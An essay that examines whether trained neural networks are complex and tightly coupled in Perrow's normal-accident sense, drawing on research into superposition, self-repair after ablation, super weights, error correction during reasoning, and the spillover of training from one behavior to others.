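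Perrow counts an interaction as linear if it is unplanned but still visible. If the hook of a crane breaks while a load hangs over a boiler, for example, the operator knows what will happen next, although no production plan includes it. This matters for a trained network because nobody designs its interactions. If every unplanned interaction were complex, all of the network's interactions would be, and the term would not distinguish a dangerous network from a harmless one. Whether a network is complex in Perrow's sense therefore depends on how many of its interactions would surprise somebody who had studied it.

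### The eight marks

| Mark of complexity | Nearest thing in a network | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Parts close together | Layers that share one stream of activations | Clear |
| Common-mode connections | Neurons that respond to several unrelated features | Clear |
| Interconnected subsystems | Circuits that share components | Clear |
| Limited substitutions | Nothing wears out or runs short | None |
| Feedback loops | Each new token becomes part of the input | Loose |
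| Multiple, interacting controls | Prompts, fine-tuning and steering | Loose |
| Indirect information | Activations without labels | Clear |
| Limited understanding | Abilities that nobody can explain | Clear, but perhaps temporary |

Proximity and common-mode connections need a closer look, and limited understanding raises a problem of its own. The other five take less time.

Circuits in a network are at least as interconnected as subsystems in a plant, because circuits can share many components.

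Substitution, as a mark of complexity, has no real counterpart in a network. In a plant, it concerns what people can use in place of a failed or missing item. A network uses up no supplies, its weights do not wear out, and a developer who suspects that a copy is damaged can load another. Networks often learn the same function more than once, but that is a kind of backup, which Perrow lists under coupling.

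Feedback is limited too. While a network processes one token, each layer passes its results only to later layers. Output returns to the first layer only as a new token, which software outside the network adds to the text. Anybody can read that token, so this loop is much easier to watch than a recycling stream in a chemical plant.

Most users have a single control, the text they type. Developers have more, including *steering*, which means strengthening or weakening one feature in the activations while the network runs. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes that people who steer one feature have reported unintended effects on others. These controls interact, but no operator has to manage them all minute by minute.

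Information about a network is indirect in an unusual way. At Three Mile Island, no instrument measured the water in the core. A developer can read every number in a network exactly, but the numbers have no labels. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers usually do not know a trained network's features and have to estimate them. The tests of these estimates can be weak. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding a dictionary of features, score almost as well on several tests when their directions barely move from random starting values, so a good score on those tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's features.

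### One stream for every layer

Perrow illustrates proximity with the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, whose cargo and engines were connected only by being near each other. The ship scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to open a tank next to the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat there, leaked around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded.

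All the layers of a transformer are neighbors in this sense, because they read from and add to the same running list of numbers, called the *residual stream*. GPT-3's 96 blocks contain 192 layers, counting attention and feed-forward layers separately. That makes 18,336 pairs in which the earlier layer can directly affect the later one.

The distance between two features in the stream depends on the angle between their directions. A layer in effect reads a feature by taking the *inner product* of the stream and the feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Each feature therefore affects the other's reading unless their directions are at right angles. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes how modifying one feature in the stream also changes the influence of features strongly aligned with it, and examines how far nearly right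 angles help researchers change one feature at a time.

The comparison with the tanker holds up well, except that the oil could escape only through a gash, while two overlapping features interfere with each other on every input that contains either of them.

### Neurons with several jobs

Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated features. Such a neuron looks like Perrow's heat exchanger, a single part with two jobs. But Shi and colleagues warn that a polysemantic neuron does not prove that the features themselves overlap.

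Suppose a layer has two neurons, feature A has the direction (0.71, 0.71), and feature B has the direction (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are at right angles. When both features are present, the activations add up to (1.41, 0), and the inner product with either direction is still 1. Sharing neurons therefore does no harm as long as nothing disturbs them.

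If only A is present, setting the first neuron to zero changes both readings: A falls from 1 to 0.5, and B falls from 0 to −0.5. A polysemantic neuron is therefore a common-mode connection when someone edits the network, but not necessarily when the network runs undisturbed.

This changes if there are more features than dimensions. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, and at most 4,096 in a stream of 4,096 numbers. Any further feature has to overlap with some of the others, and then the presence of one disturbs the reading of another.

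### Superposition

The storage of more features than a network has dimensions is called **superposition**. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first clear demonstration of it, though others had suspected it before. They trained very small networks to squeeze a long list of feature values, *x*, into a shorter list of activations and then recover it:

*x′* = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*).

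Here *W* compresses the list, *Wᵀ* (the same table with rows and columns swapped) reconstructs the features, *b* is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training reduced the squared error, weighting some features more than others.

In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features. When all the features were present most of the time, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

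Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between the benefit of storing another feature and the harm from *interference*, the false reading that one feature causes in another. The balance favors storing more features when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. If two independent features are each present with probability *p*, they occur together with probability *p*², or once in 10,000 inputs when *p* is 1 percent. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) also uses this point to explain why networks can tolerate superposition. When only one feature is present, the false readings are often small or negative, and the offset and ReLU can remove them.

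The pentagon shows what happens when that protection fails. Take five features whose directions have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart. Read each feature by its inner product, and report it only if the reading is above 0.4. (This threshold is only for illustration; a trained network would learn its own offsets.)

| Features present | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 | Reported |
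|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 | 1 and 2 |

The network's output is correct when either feature 1 or feature 3 is present alone. When both are present, they nearly cancel each other's readings, while their small contributions to feature 2's reading add up. The output then indicates only feature 2, which is absent, and misses the two that are present. Testing each of the five features separately would reveal no fault. Of the ten possible pairs, the five pairs of neighbors give correct outputs, and the other five all fail in this way.

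A different threshold would not help, because the absent feature has a higher reading than the present ones. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. If features are always fully on or off, a better method could use the length of the activations to identify features 1 and 3. If features vary in strength, feature 2 at 62 percent produces the same activations as features 1 and 3 at full strength, so no method can tell the two cases apart from those activations alone.

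The pentagon exaggerates the problem because it is so crowded. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit for the largest overlap when *d* directions of length 1 share *m* dimensions:

√((*d* − *m*) / (*m*(*d* − 1))).

For the pentagon, this limit is 0.61. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B, a language model, has a stream of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. With one direction for each token, the limit is only about 0.015. Real overlaps can be much larger, but large spaces still have room for a great many directions that hardly interfere.

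On the other hand, a large network has many features present at once. Suppose it has 10,000 features, each present on one token in a thousand, independently of the others. Any particular pair occurs together once in a million tokens on average, but about 50 pairs occur together on an average token. Most of their overlaps will be too small to matter, so the danger lies in the few combinations with large overlaps.

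Training may make the worst combinations of features hard to find. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that models can learn to overlap features that rarely occur together. This reduces errors on ordinary text, but it probably leaves the strongest interference in combinations that testers also rarely see. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that features critical to safety may need cleaner directions than rare features usually get. A feature can easily be both critical and rare. Requests for help with weapons, for example, are rare in ordinary text, so a network that assigns space by frequency would do little to keep their features separate from others.

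### What later work changed

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results would apply to real networks. Later work has mostly supported the basic idea. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that language models use strong superposition. In its toy models, this makes the loss fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, which could help explain why larger models predict text better. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which still calls superposition only "a leading account", found a sharp change in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Some features get almost no direction until the model reaches a critical width, above which every feature has one and the loss grows roughly with the square of the number of features present. This growth is expected if pairs of features caused most of the error.

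The larger revision is that interference can be useful. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied features that occur independently, but words do not. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to store which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages of internet text. When the network had little space, or when training penalized large weights, it gave related words similar directions. The presence of "December" then strengthened the network's reading of "Christmas", which helped because the two words often occur together. The directions for the months formed a circle, as researchers have also found in real language models.

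Other work suggests the same thing. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compared features with human ratings of meaning and found evidence that models use overlap between features to encode how they are related. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* suggests that the side effects of steering may depend on meaning rather than chance. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental from structural interference and proposes studying the relations among all features at once instead of only in pairs.

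These results make networks look less complex in Perrow's sense. If a developer strengthens a "December" feature and finds more Christmas in the output, the interaction is unplanned but hardly mysterious. Random collisions would be much harder to foresee. But Prieto and colleagues note that interference fits the data less well when words occur together in different patterns from those in training. The overlap that fills in a missing "Christmas" in ordinary text could then add one where it doesn't belong.

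### Can anyone measure complexity?

We cannot tell from Perrow's lists whether a network is *more* complex than a nuclear plant. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objected that the theory's concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear what they cover, and that Perrow gave no criteria for measuring complexity or coupling. This objection is serious because anyone who knows that a system has had a bad accident can find some of the eight marks in it.

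*Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted that few people had tested the theory since 1984, and tested it on refineries. To quantify Perrow's idea, Frederick Wolf treated a refinery as a network of processing units, pipes and connection points, and used their numbers to estimate how many states the plant could be in, as Sammarco explains in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*. Refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases, fires and explosions. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), Wolf also studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found that the resources available to a refinery were related to its accidental releases. He suggested that tight coupling can come from managers' budgets as well as from the process itself.

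The result supports Perrow, but not very strongly. Wolf counted releases of every kind, whereas Perrow's theory is about system accidents, which he estimated are a small minority. Age could also explain part of the pattern. *Sources of technology failure* (2023) quotes Hopkins on a study of American refineries in which the largest and most complex refineries were also the oldest. And Wolf's index applies only to refineries.

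Sammarco took a more general approach, graphing which variables depend on which others in a computer system that controls the lights in an office. From such graphs he computed 15 measures meant to capture three of Perrow's marks of complexity: interconnection, common-mode connections and multiple controls. One measure, for instance, counted the arrows leaving a variable to show how many others it affected. Thirty-two volunteers then worked through three scenarios, each in a simpler and a more complex version, and rated how predictable, observable and usable the system was. Sammarco discarded the data from four whose answers looked unreliable.

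Five of the 15 measures correlated with the ratings. The strongest correlation, 0.54, was with the number of independent paths around a critical variable, and the other four were between 0.27 and 0.32. In the first scenario, the median rating for predictability was 4.38 out of 5 for the simpler version and 2.42 for the more complex one. So people do notice the kind of complexity that a graph can show. But the study covered only one system, and it measured people's impressions rather than accidents.

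Neither method carries over to a neural network. In a simple layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, every input has a link to every output, so each has 1,000 arrows. The layer's design fixes this count, so it doesn't reflect what the network has learned. It is the same before training, when the weights are random, as it is after training, even if the layer has learned to copy each input to one output and 999,000 of its million weights are zero.

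Ignoring weak links would be an improvement, but not enough of one. Two strong weights can cancel out, as they did for input C in the two-weight network, and many weak ones can add up. A better measure would look at results. For two features or components A and B, the *interaction effect* is the part of their joint result that their separate effects do not add up to:

*f*(A and B) − *f*(A alone) − *f*(B alone) + *f*(neither).

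In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 both affect the reading of feature 2. Their interaction effect on the raw reading is 0.62 − 0.31 − 0.31 + 0 = 0, because their overlaps add. Their interaction effect on the final report, where 1 means "present", is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because the reading crosses the threshold only when both features are present. Measuring overlap alone would miss this interaction, so a developer has to measure the effect on an output that matters.

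A large interaction effect is still not complex in Perrow's sense if everybody expected it. A usable measure might work like this:

1. Fix the list of components before the test.
2. Ask a developer, or a program that stands in for one, to predict which pairs will have large interaction effects on a chosen behavior.
3. Measure the effects on a sample of realistic inputs.
4. Report the share of large effects that the prediction missed.

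This would replace Perrow's rough guess about how many interactions in a risky system are linear with a measurement. It may also be feasible for small models. The decomposed model of Bushnaq and colleagues has 9,972 components, which form about 50 million pairs, but only about 205 components matter for a typical token, and those form about 21,000 pairs. Testing groups of three or more would remain infeasible. Switching components off can also put a network into states that it never reaches in use.

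In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have already tested a simpler kind of prediction. They asked language models two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and kept only cases where the model could answer each step separately. They used the activations for the separate steps to compute how much the directions overlapped, without running the combined question. For two directions, their measure is half the absolute value of the overlap. In the pentagon, that is 0.40 for the pairs that fail and 0.15 for the pairs that work.

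The measure predicted failures quite well. When Lu and colleagues grouped the questions by overlap, the correlation between overlap and accuracy in Llama-3.2-3B was −0.855. Grouping smooths out differences between individual questions, so this figure overstates how well overlap predicts whether a single answer is correct. Two larger models from other developers showed a similar pattern. It also held for facts that a model knew in English but had to recall in another language, except for Chinese in one model. The measure also predicted errors in small networks trained on made-up commands such as "jump left twice".

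The finding seems to contradict Prieto and colleagues' claim that overlap can help. The most likely explanation is that overlap helps with combinations that were common in training and hurts with unusual ones. Lu and colleagues did not show that overlap causes the errors, because they did not intervene on it. They also had to subtract the average activations for each type of prompt before measuring the angles, because these averages would otherwise have dominated the result. Even so, they predicted which harmless parts would fail in combination before anyone had tried combining them, which Perrow's designers could not do.

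### Complexity or ignorance?

Correct predictions like these are a problem for the claim that networks are complex. If an interaction is complex only while nobody expects it, each correct prediction makes the network a little less complex, even though its weights haven't changed. The eighth mark of complexity, limited understanding, explicitly depends on what people know.

Perrow accepted that complexity can decline. He thought many production processes had probably started out complex and tightly coupled, before experience and better designs removed the unsuspected interactions. Air traffic control was one of his examples, and *Accidents, Normal* adds that the jet engine is less complex than the piston engine. In both cases, though, engineers changed the system as well as learning about it, and the jet engine is a different machine from the piston engine.

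There is a fairly strong case that the opacity of networks is just researchers' ignorance. Researchers can record every activation, repeat any run exactly and change one number at a time, which no reactor operator could do. The circle in which networks arrange the months looked odd until Prieto and colleagues traced it to how the months occur together in text. Researchers will probably find similar explanations for more of today's surprises.

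Some of the complexity, however, belongs to the network. When the pentagon turns features 1 and 3 into a weak feature 2, the later layers can't recover the original features. A researcher could see what happened by looking at the original input, but the network would still give the wrong answer.

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) takes up the idea that a model with superposition imitates a larger conceivable model, which computes the same function with a separate neuron for each feature and no interference. If so, the interference comes from fitting the computation into a small network, not from the task. The larger model could not compute exactly the same function where interference changes an answer, and Elhage and colleagues more carefully call the small network a *noisy* simulation. A chemical plant reuses waste heat to save fuel, and a network shares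 directions among features to save width. Both savings add interactions, and a developer could pay for a larger network to have fewer of them.

Understanding an interaction is therefore different from removing it. If a developer knew every overlap in a network but left the weights alone, the network would make the same errors as before, but the developer would now anticipate them. This would move the network on Perrow's chart from the nuclear plant toward the dam.

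Knowing the rules also doesn't let a developer foresee every case. The components of that one small model form about 165 billion groups of three, and a developer who knows how each component works still doesn't know which groups to check. The dangerous combinations may also differ between models, so a developer who has found them in one model will have to check again in the next. In the small networks that Lu and colleagues trained, the arrangement of the directions changed with the size of the network and with the share of commands included in its training.

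## Is a network tightly coupled while it is running?

In Perrow's theory, an unexpected interaction becomes an accident when it spreads before anyone can contain it. Whether this can happen inside a running network depends on how tightly its parts are coupled. The natural place to look for that coupling is one *forward pass*, the computation that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token.

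| Mark of tight coupling | In one forward pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No delays possible | No layer waits, but the software could pause at any point | Tight only in practice |
| Fixed order of steps | The layers always run in the same order | Tight by design, looser in effect |
| One method only | Every token goes through the same sequence of layers, but several heads may support one answer | Mixed |
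| Little slack | Features crowd the activations, but many layers add little | Mixed |
| Buffers and backups only where designers put them | Later parts partly make up for a missing one, although nobody designed them to | Loose |
| Substitutions limited and planned in advance | Most parts have partial substitutes, but a few weights have none | Loose, with exceptions |

In Perrow's account, a tightly coupled process cannot be delayed. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, could not pause the heating of the core while they thought. A forward pass can be delayed, even though a disturbance in an early layer normally reaches the output in a fraction of a second. Software can halt the pass after any layer, store the activations for a week, and then finish with the same result. Companies run it without pausing because their users want quick answers.

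The other marks of tight coupling depend on whether the network has alternative routes to the same answer. Researchers can't tell this from its design, so they look for such routes by *ablation*, which means switching off a part or replacing its output, then measuring the effect on the answer.

### When a part is missing

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether losing an important layer breaks the later layers that rely on it. They gave 1,209 prompts to a language model with seven billion weights. Each prompt called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They then replaced one layer's output with what that layer had produced for a different prompt, and measured how much each later layer's support for the answer changed. They measured support in *logits*, the scores that a network gives tokens before it converts the scores into probabilities.

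When McGrath and colleagues disabled an attention layer, a later one often increased its support for the answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. These effects were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The other attention layers hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that layers are typically "relatively loosely coupled".

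This response is called *self-repair*. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for it by removing single attention heads while models processed ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, and removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and erratic. On some tokens it was negligible, and on others removing the head improved the answer.

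Part of the effect comes from rescaling rather than from backups. Just before the output, a network divides its activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually makes that size smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. By a rough estimate, this accounts for up to 30 percent of the repair. Rushing and Nanda also set aside the cases that matter most to accident theory, in which later parts did worse after the removal. They call this downstream breakage.

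### Backup or brake?

Suppose one part of a network adds 1.0 to the score of an answer, and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. If a researcher removes the first part, the second has nothing to respond to and stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. The researcher could mistake this for a backup supplying the missing 0.7.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair is generally like a brake easing off rather than a backup switching on. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, found the one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict, and weakened the signal in those neurons by measured amounts. A brake should ease off in proportion as the signal weakens, while a backup should do nothing until the signal has fallen past some point. Of the 81 later components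 they examined, 68 responded linearly, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 passing it on. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the response at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9 percent of the component's range.

That is strong evidence for brakes, at least on this task. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) starts from the opposite idea, that some backups are dormant and look irrelevant while the network is intact. The method removes the main components first, then ranks the others by how much more their removal now matters. It recovered the known backup heads for the sentence about John and Mary and worked on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues classed seven of the ten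 heads they could test as brakes, and the other three did not fit their rule. A network may well contain both brakes and dormant backups.

For Perrow's purposes, either kind is a buffer, since it keeps part of a disturbance from reaching the output. It matters more whether the buffers survive as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. In each model, they removed enough of the heads that retrieve Mary's name that her lead over John would fall by 0.5 logits if nothing else changed.

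The smallest model, with 410 million weights, recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. In the largest, with 12 billion weights, the lead still fell by about 0.38 logits. The small model normally suppresses the right name by about 1.1 logits and the large one by only 0.2, so the large one had less suppression to remove. Its other heads also compensated less. The trend held in a second family of models, though Gupta and colleagues studied only one skill, and both families are several years old. Even so, the results give developers reason not to assume that a large model will absorb damage because a small one did.

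### Deleting and swapping layers

Removing whole layers is a cruder test, and networks do surprisingly well on it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any one layer except the first barely affected how well a model predicted text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted layers and swapped neighboring ones in eight models, which kept 72 to 95 percent of their next-token prediction accuracy without retraining. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) takes its title from similar findings.

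Swapping layers tests Perrow's second mark of tight coupling, a fixed order of steps. A network's design fixes the order of its layers, but the network often tolerates a different order, so many neighboring layers cannot depend on each other very much. The residual stream helps explain this, because everything the earlier layers wrote still reaches the later ones when a layer is missing.

Later work points the same way. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how skipping a layer affects all the layers after it. Nearly all layers seemed to matter for the current token, but those in the second half depended very little on each other. Deeper models also seemed to spread the same kind of computation over more layers rather than do more of it. Such underused layers are a kind of slack that nobody designed. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*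 (2025) found the same underuse in Qwen-2.5 models that varied in size and training, and on tasks of varying difficulty, although it describes some of its measures as unstable.

Lad and colleagues found that models with more layers were more robust. This is probably compatible with Gupta and colleagues' result, though the two seem to conflict. In a deep model each layer does a small share of the computation, so predictions stay good on average when one layer is removed. Gupta and colleagues damaged the heads behind a single skill, and did so equally in every model. Average performance on ordinary text can stay high while one skill gets much worse.

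### Weights that nothing can replace

The tolerance has exceptions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single weight to zero can destroy a model's ability to write text. Llama-7B has one such weight among about seven billion, according to *The Super Weight*, Apple's summary of that research. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, harmed the model only slightly.

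A super weight is usually in an early feed-forward layer, where it produces one enormous activation. The residual stream carries that activation through all the later layers, at the same position and nearly the same size whatever the prompt. Among other effects, the activation lowers the probability of very common words such as "the". Without it, the model tends to predict those words in place of more meaningful ones.

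Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They measured *perplexity*, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 13 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to 47,951. Zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B cut its score on a set of school science questions from 80 percent to 26 percent, roughly what guessing would give. Performance collapsed in all five models for which Yu and colleagues had located the weights.

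Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in five other models and saw no effect. They infer that super weights are not universal, but this inference is weak because Apple's researchers had already shown that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. A better search would look for the weights that cause the enormous activations.

Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*. Their feed-forward layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. This design might be expected to spread the risk, but Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found a few indispensable experts in every such model they examined. The result for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, is the clearest:

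| Experts removed from DeepSeek-R1 | Average score on five hard tests |
|---|---|
| None | 75.6 |
| 10 of 15,677, chosen at random | 75.5 |
| The 10 "super experts" | 1.8 |

Not every mixture of experts depends on single *weights* in this way. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a company blog post, describes a small test that zeroed candidate super weights in several of these models. Only Qwen3 stopped writing coherent text. Qwen3's critical weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Wesel suspects that the other models' training spread work more evenly among the experts, but he did not test this.

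### How both results can be true

Random damage almost never hits a critical part. If a researcher removes 10 of DeepSeek-R1's 15,677 experts at random, the chance of removing at least one of the 10 super experts is about 0.6 percent. For Llama-7B, removing a million weights at random would miss the super weight more than 99.9 percent of the time. Averaging results over random removals will therefore make a network look robust whether or not it has a fatal weak point.

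The two kinds of part also do different work. Most heads and layers add a modest amount to a sum, so removing one changes the sum a little. A super weight sets a reference value that all the later layers depend on, which makes it a very tight common-mode connection in Perrow's terms. Heads normally direct spare attention to particular tokens, often the first in the text, and super experts mark those tokens, so when Su and colleagues removed these experts, they disrupted attention throughout the network.

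Most pairs of parts in a network are loosely coupled, but nearly everything is tightly coupled to a few points. The loss of a super weight is still a component failure accident, much like the collapse of a dam, rather than a system accident. One part fails, and the damage follows a path that researchers have since traced from the weight to the output.

Perrow's last two marks of tight coupling fit less well, because they allow a tightly coupled system only the buffers and substitutes that its designers put in. Training has given networks substitutes that nobody planned, and these take effect within the same forward pass. Perrow's scheme doesn't account for a process that is too fast for people to improvise but has accidental buffers.

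It is unclear why training would produce mechanisms that compensate for damage. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break parts of a network, which would favor networks that can cope, but they call this conjecture. Engineers, however, deliberately added the residual stream, mainly to make deep networks easier to train, and it also provides some of the tolerance for missing layers.

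Unplanned buffers come with no specification, which is a drawback for developers. Their strength varies from token to token and from model to model, and they may not cover the parts that matter most. No substitute for a lost super weight appeared on its own, but *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes training a small patch that restored about 93 percent of the performance OLMo-1B had lost. Perrow would expect a tight connection to need a remedy that someone deliberately built.

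### Damage in the laboratory and faults in use

Deployed models seldom fail because they lose a part. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair puzzling because it protects against something a model never encounters in use. Rushing and Nanda add that ablation can put a network into states that no input would produce, and its behavior in those states may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

This objection doesn't apply to some of the evidence. Ahmad and colleagues kept the signal between its values for a true statement and for its false partner, and found their straight lines within that range. Compression also damages models in actual use, since companies often store weights with fewer digits to save memory. When Gupta and colleagues did this rather crudely to ten heads in the smallest Pythia model, the heads lost 1.70 logits of support for the right name, but the model's answer lost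 only 0.54. Larger models again made up less of the loss.

The best evidence from undamaged networks is in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The pattern was absent early in training and grew as training went on.

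A running network is tightly coupled in one sense, because each layer responds immediately to the one before it. But that response can shrink a disturbance instead of spreading it. Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer canceled a change almost completely in some directions and increased it by about half in others. Whether a disturbance dies out or grows therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

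They suggest that a layer produces several readings of a token and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. In the number 1,808,202, for instance, one layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million" for the last group of digits, and the next would remove the wrong ones. They did not test this idea. If it is right, networks routinely correct their own small errors. This would still offer little protection against a misreading that fits the context, because nothing in the signal would cause later layers to remove it.

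### Errors in generated text

An answer may take thousands of forward passes, and each one takes the text written so far as input, so a wrong step in a calculation can cause errors in every later step. The model normally cannot delete what it has written, but it can write that the step was wrong and redo it.

In this respect, text is much more loosely coupled than a forward pass. A model that reasons in writing can take longer, change the order of its steps, or try another method, and these are all marks of loose coupling. How much this helps depends on two rates. Suppose that at each step a correct solution goes wrong with a certain probability, and a wrong one gets back on course with another:

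| Chance of an error per step | Chance of a correction per step | Solutions on course after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 13% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% |
| 2% | 5% | 71% |

The rates are invented, but they show why a low error rate alone is a poor guide to accuracy in long answers. A model that rarely errs but never corrects itself does far worse than one that errs twice as often but sometimes corrects its mistakes.

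Experiments on damaged reasoning models are consistent with this. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports that when researchers removed part of such a model, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by only 1.9 percentage points, but the average length of its reasoning doubled, from 386 to 799 tokens. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, the reasoning grew by a quarter and accuracy fell by 14 points. The model also hit the length limit in an additional 13 percent of attempts.

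The damaged model may have made more mistakes and used extra text to recover from them, which worked on the easy problems but exhausted the available space on the hard ones. The extra text could also be mere repetition. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) gives some support to this second explanation. Removing even a few layers caused severe failures on tests that need long reasoning, while performance on tests of knowledge held steady. The damaged models fell into loops and reflected less on their own work, and modest retraining helped little. Damage can therefore cause errors and also weaken a model's ability to correct them, and short tests will not detect that weakening.

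Accuracy and length cannot separate the two rates. A more direct test would be to insert a wrong step into a half-finished solution and count how often the model builds on it, how often it corrects it, and how many tokens the correction takes. Repeating this with errors at different points would show whether early mistakes are harder to correct than late ones.

A model also can't correct every mistake by writing more text, however long it reasons. Fixing a mistake in a draft takes only some extra tokens. But if the model controls other software and has already sent a payment or deleted a file, it can report the mistake in its next sentence and still may have no way to undo it.

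## Is a network tightly coupled when its weights are changed?

A change to the weights, unlike a mistake in one conversation, affects every later use of the model. Machine learning engineers call the general problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because a new input signal or setting can alter how a system uses all the others. When a model is trained on one behavior, the effects on its other behaviors range from alarmingly widespread to almost none. If behaviors always depended on each other as much as the slogan suggests, training would couple them as tightly as the parts of a reactor. A short calculation explains much of why some effects spread further than others.

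### How one training step moves another answer

Let *f*(*x*) be a network's output for an input *x*. After a small training step on *x*, the output for another input, *x′*, changes by

Δ*f*(*x′*) ≈ −η ∇*f*(*x′*) · ∇*L*(*x*),

where ∇*L*(*x*) lists the training gradient for every weight and ∇*f*(*x′*) lists the sensitivity of the output for *x′* to each weight.

The loss on *x* depends on the weights only through *f*(*x*). So ∇*L*(*x*) equals ∇*f*(*x*) times an error signal *e*, the rate at which the loss rises as the output rises, and

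Δ*f*(*x′*) ≈ −η *e* [∇*f*(*x′*) · ∇*f*(*x*)].

Spillover therefore depends on the learning rate, how wrong the network was about *x*, and how much the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way.

For example, a network might have two weights, both zero, and output *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. A developer trains it to output 1 for the input (1, 0), using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 1. The error signal is 0 − 1 = −1, so the gradient of the loss is (−1, 0), and one step of gradient descent changes the weights to (1, 0).

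| Input | Inner product with (1, 0) | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the trained input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

All four inputs go through the same two weights. Yet the output for one untrained input has moved most of the way to the trained answer, the output for another has not moved, and the output for a third has moved in the opposite direction. The angle between the gradients determines which happens.

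In a large network, a step that teaches one skill could barely affect most unrelated skills, because two random unit vectors in a billion dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.00003 in magnitude. But gradients in a trained network are not random, because training has built features that many behaviors use. Small effects can also add up over thousands of steps if they all push the same way.

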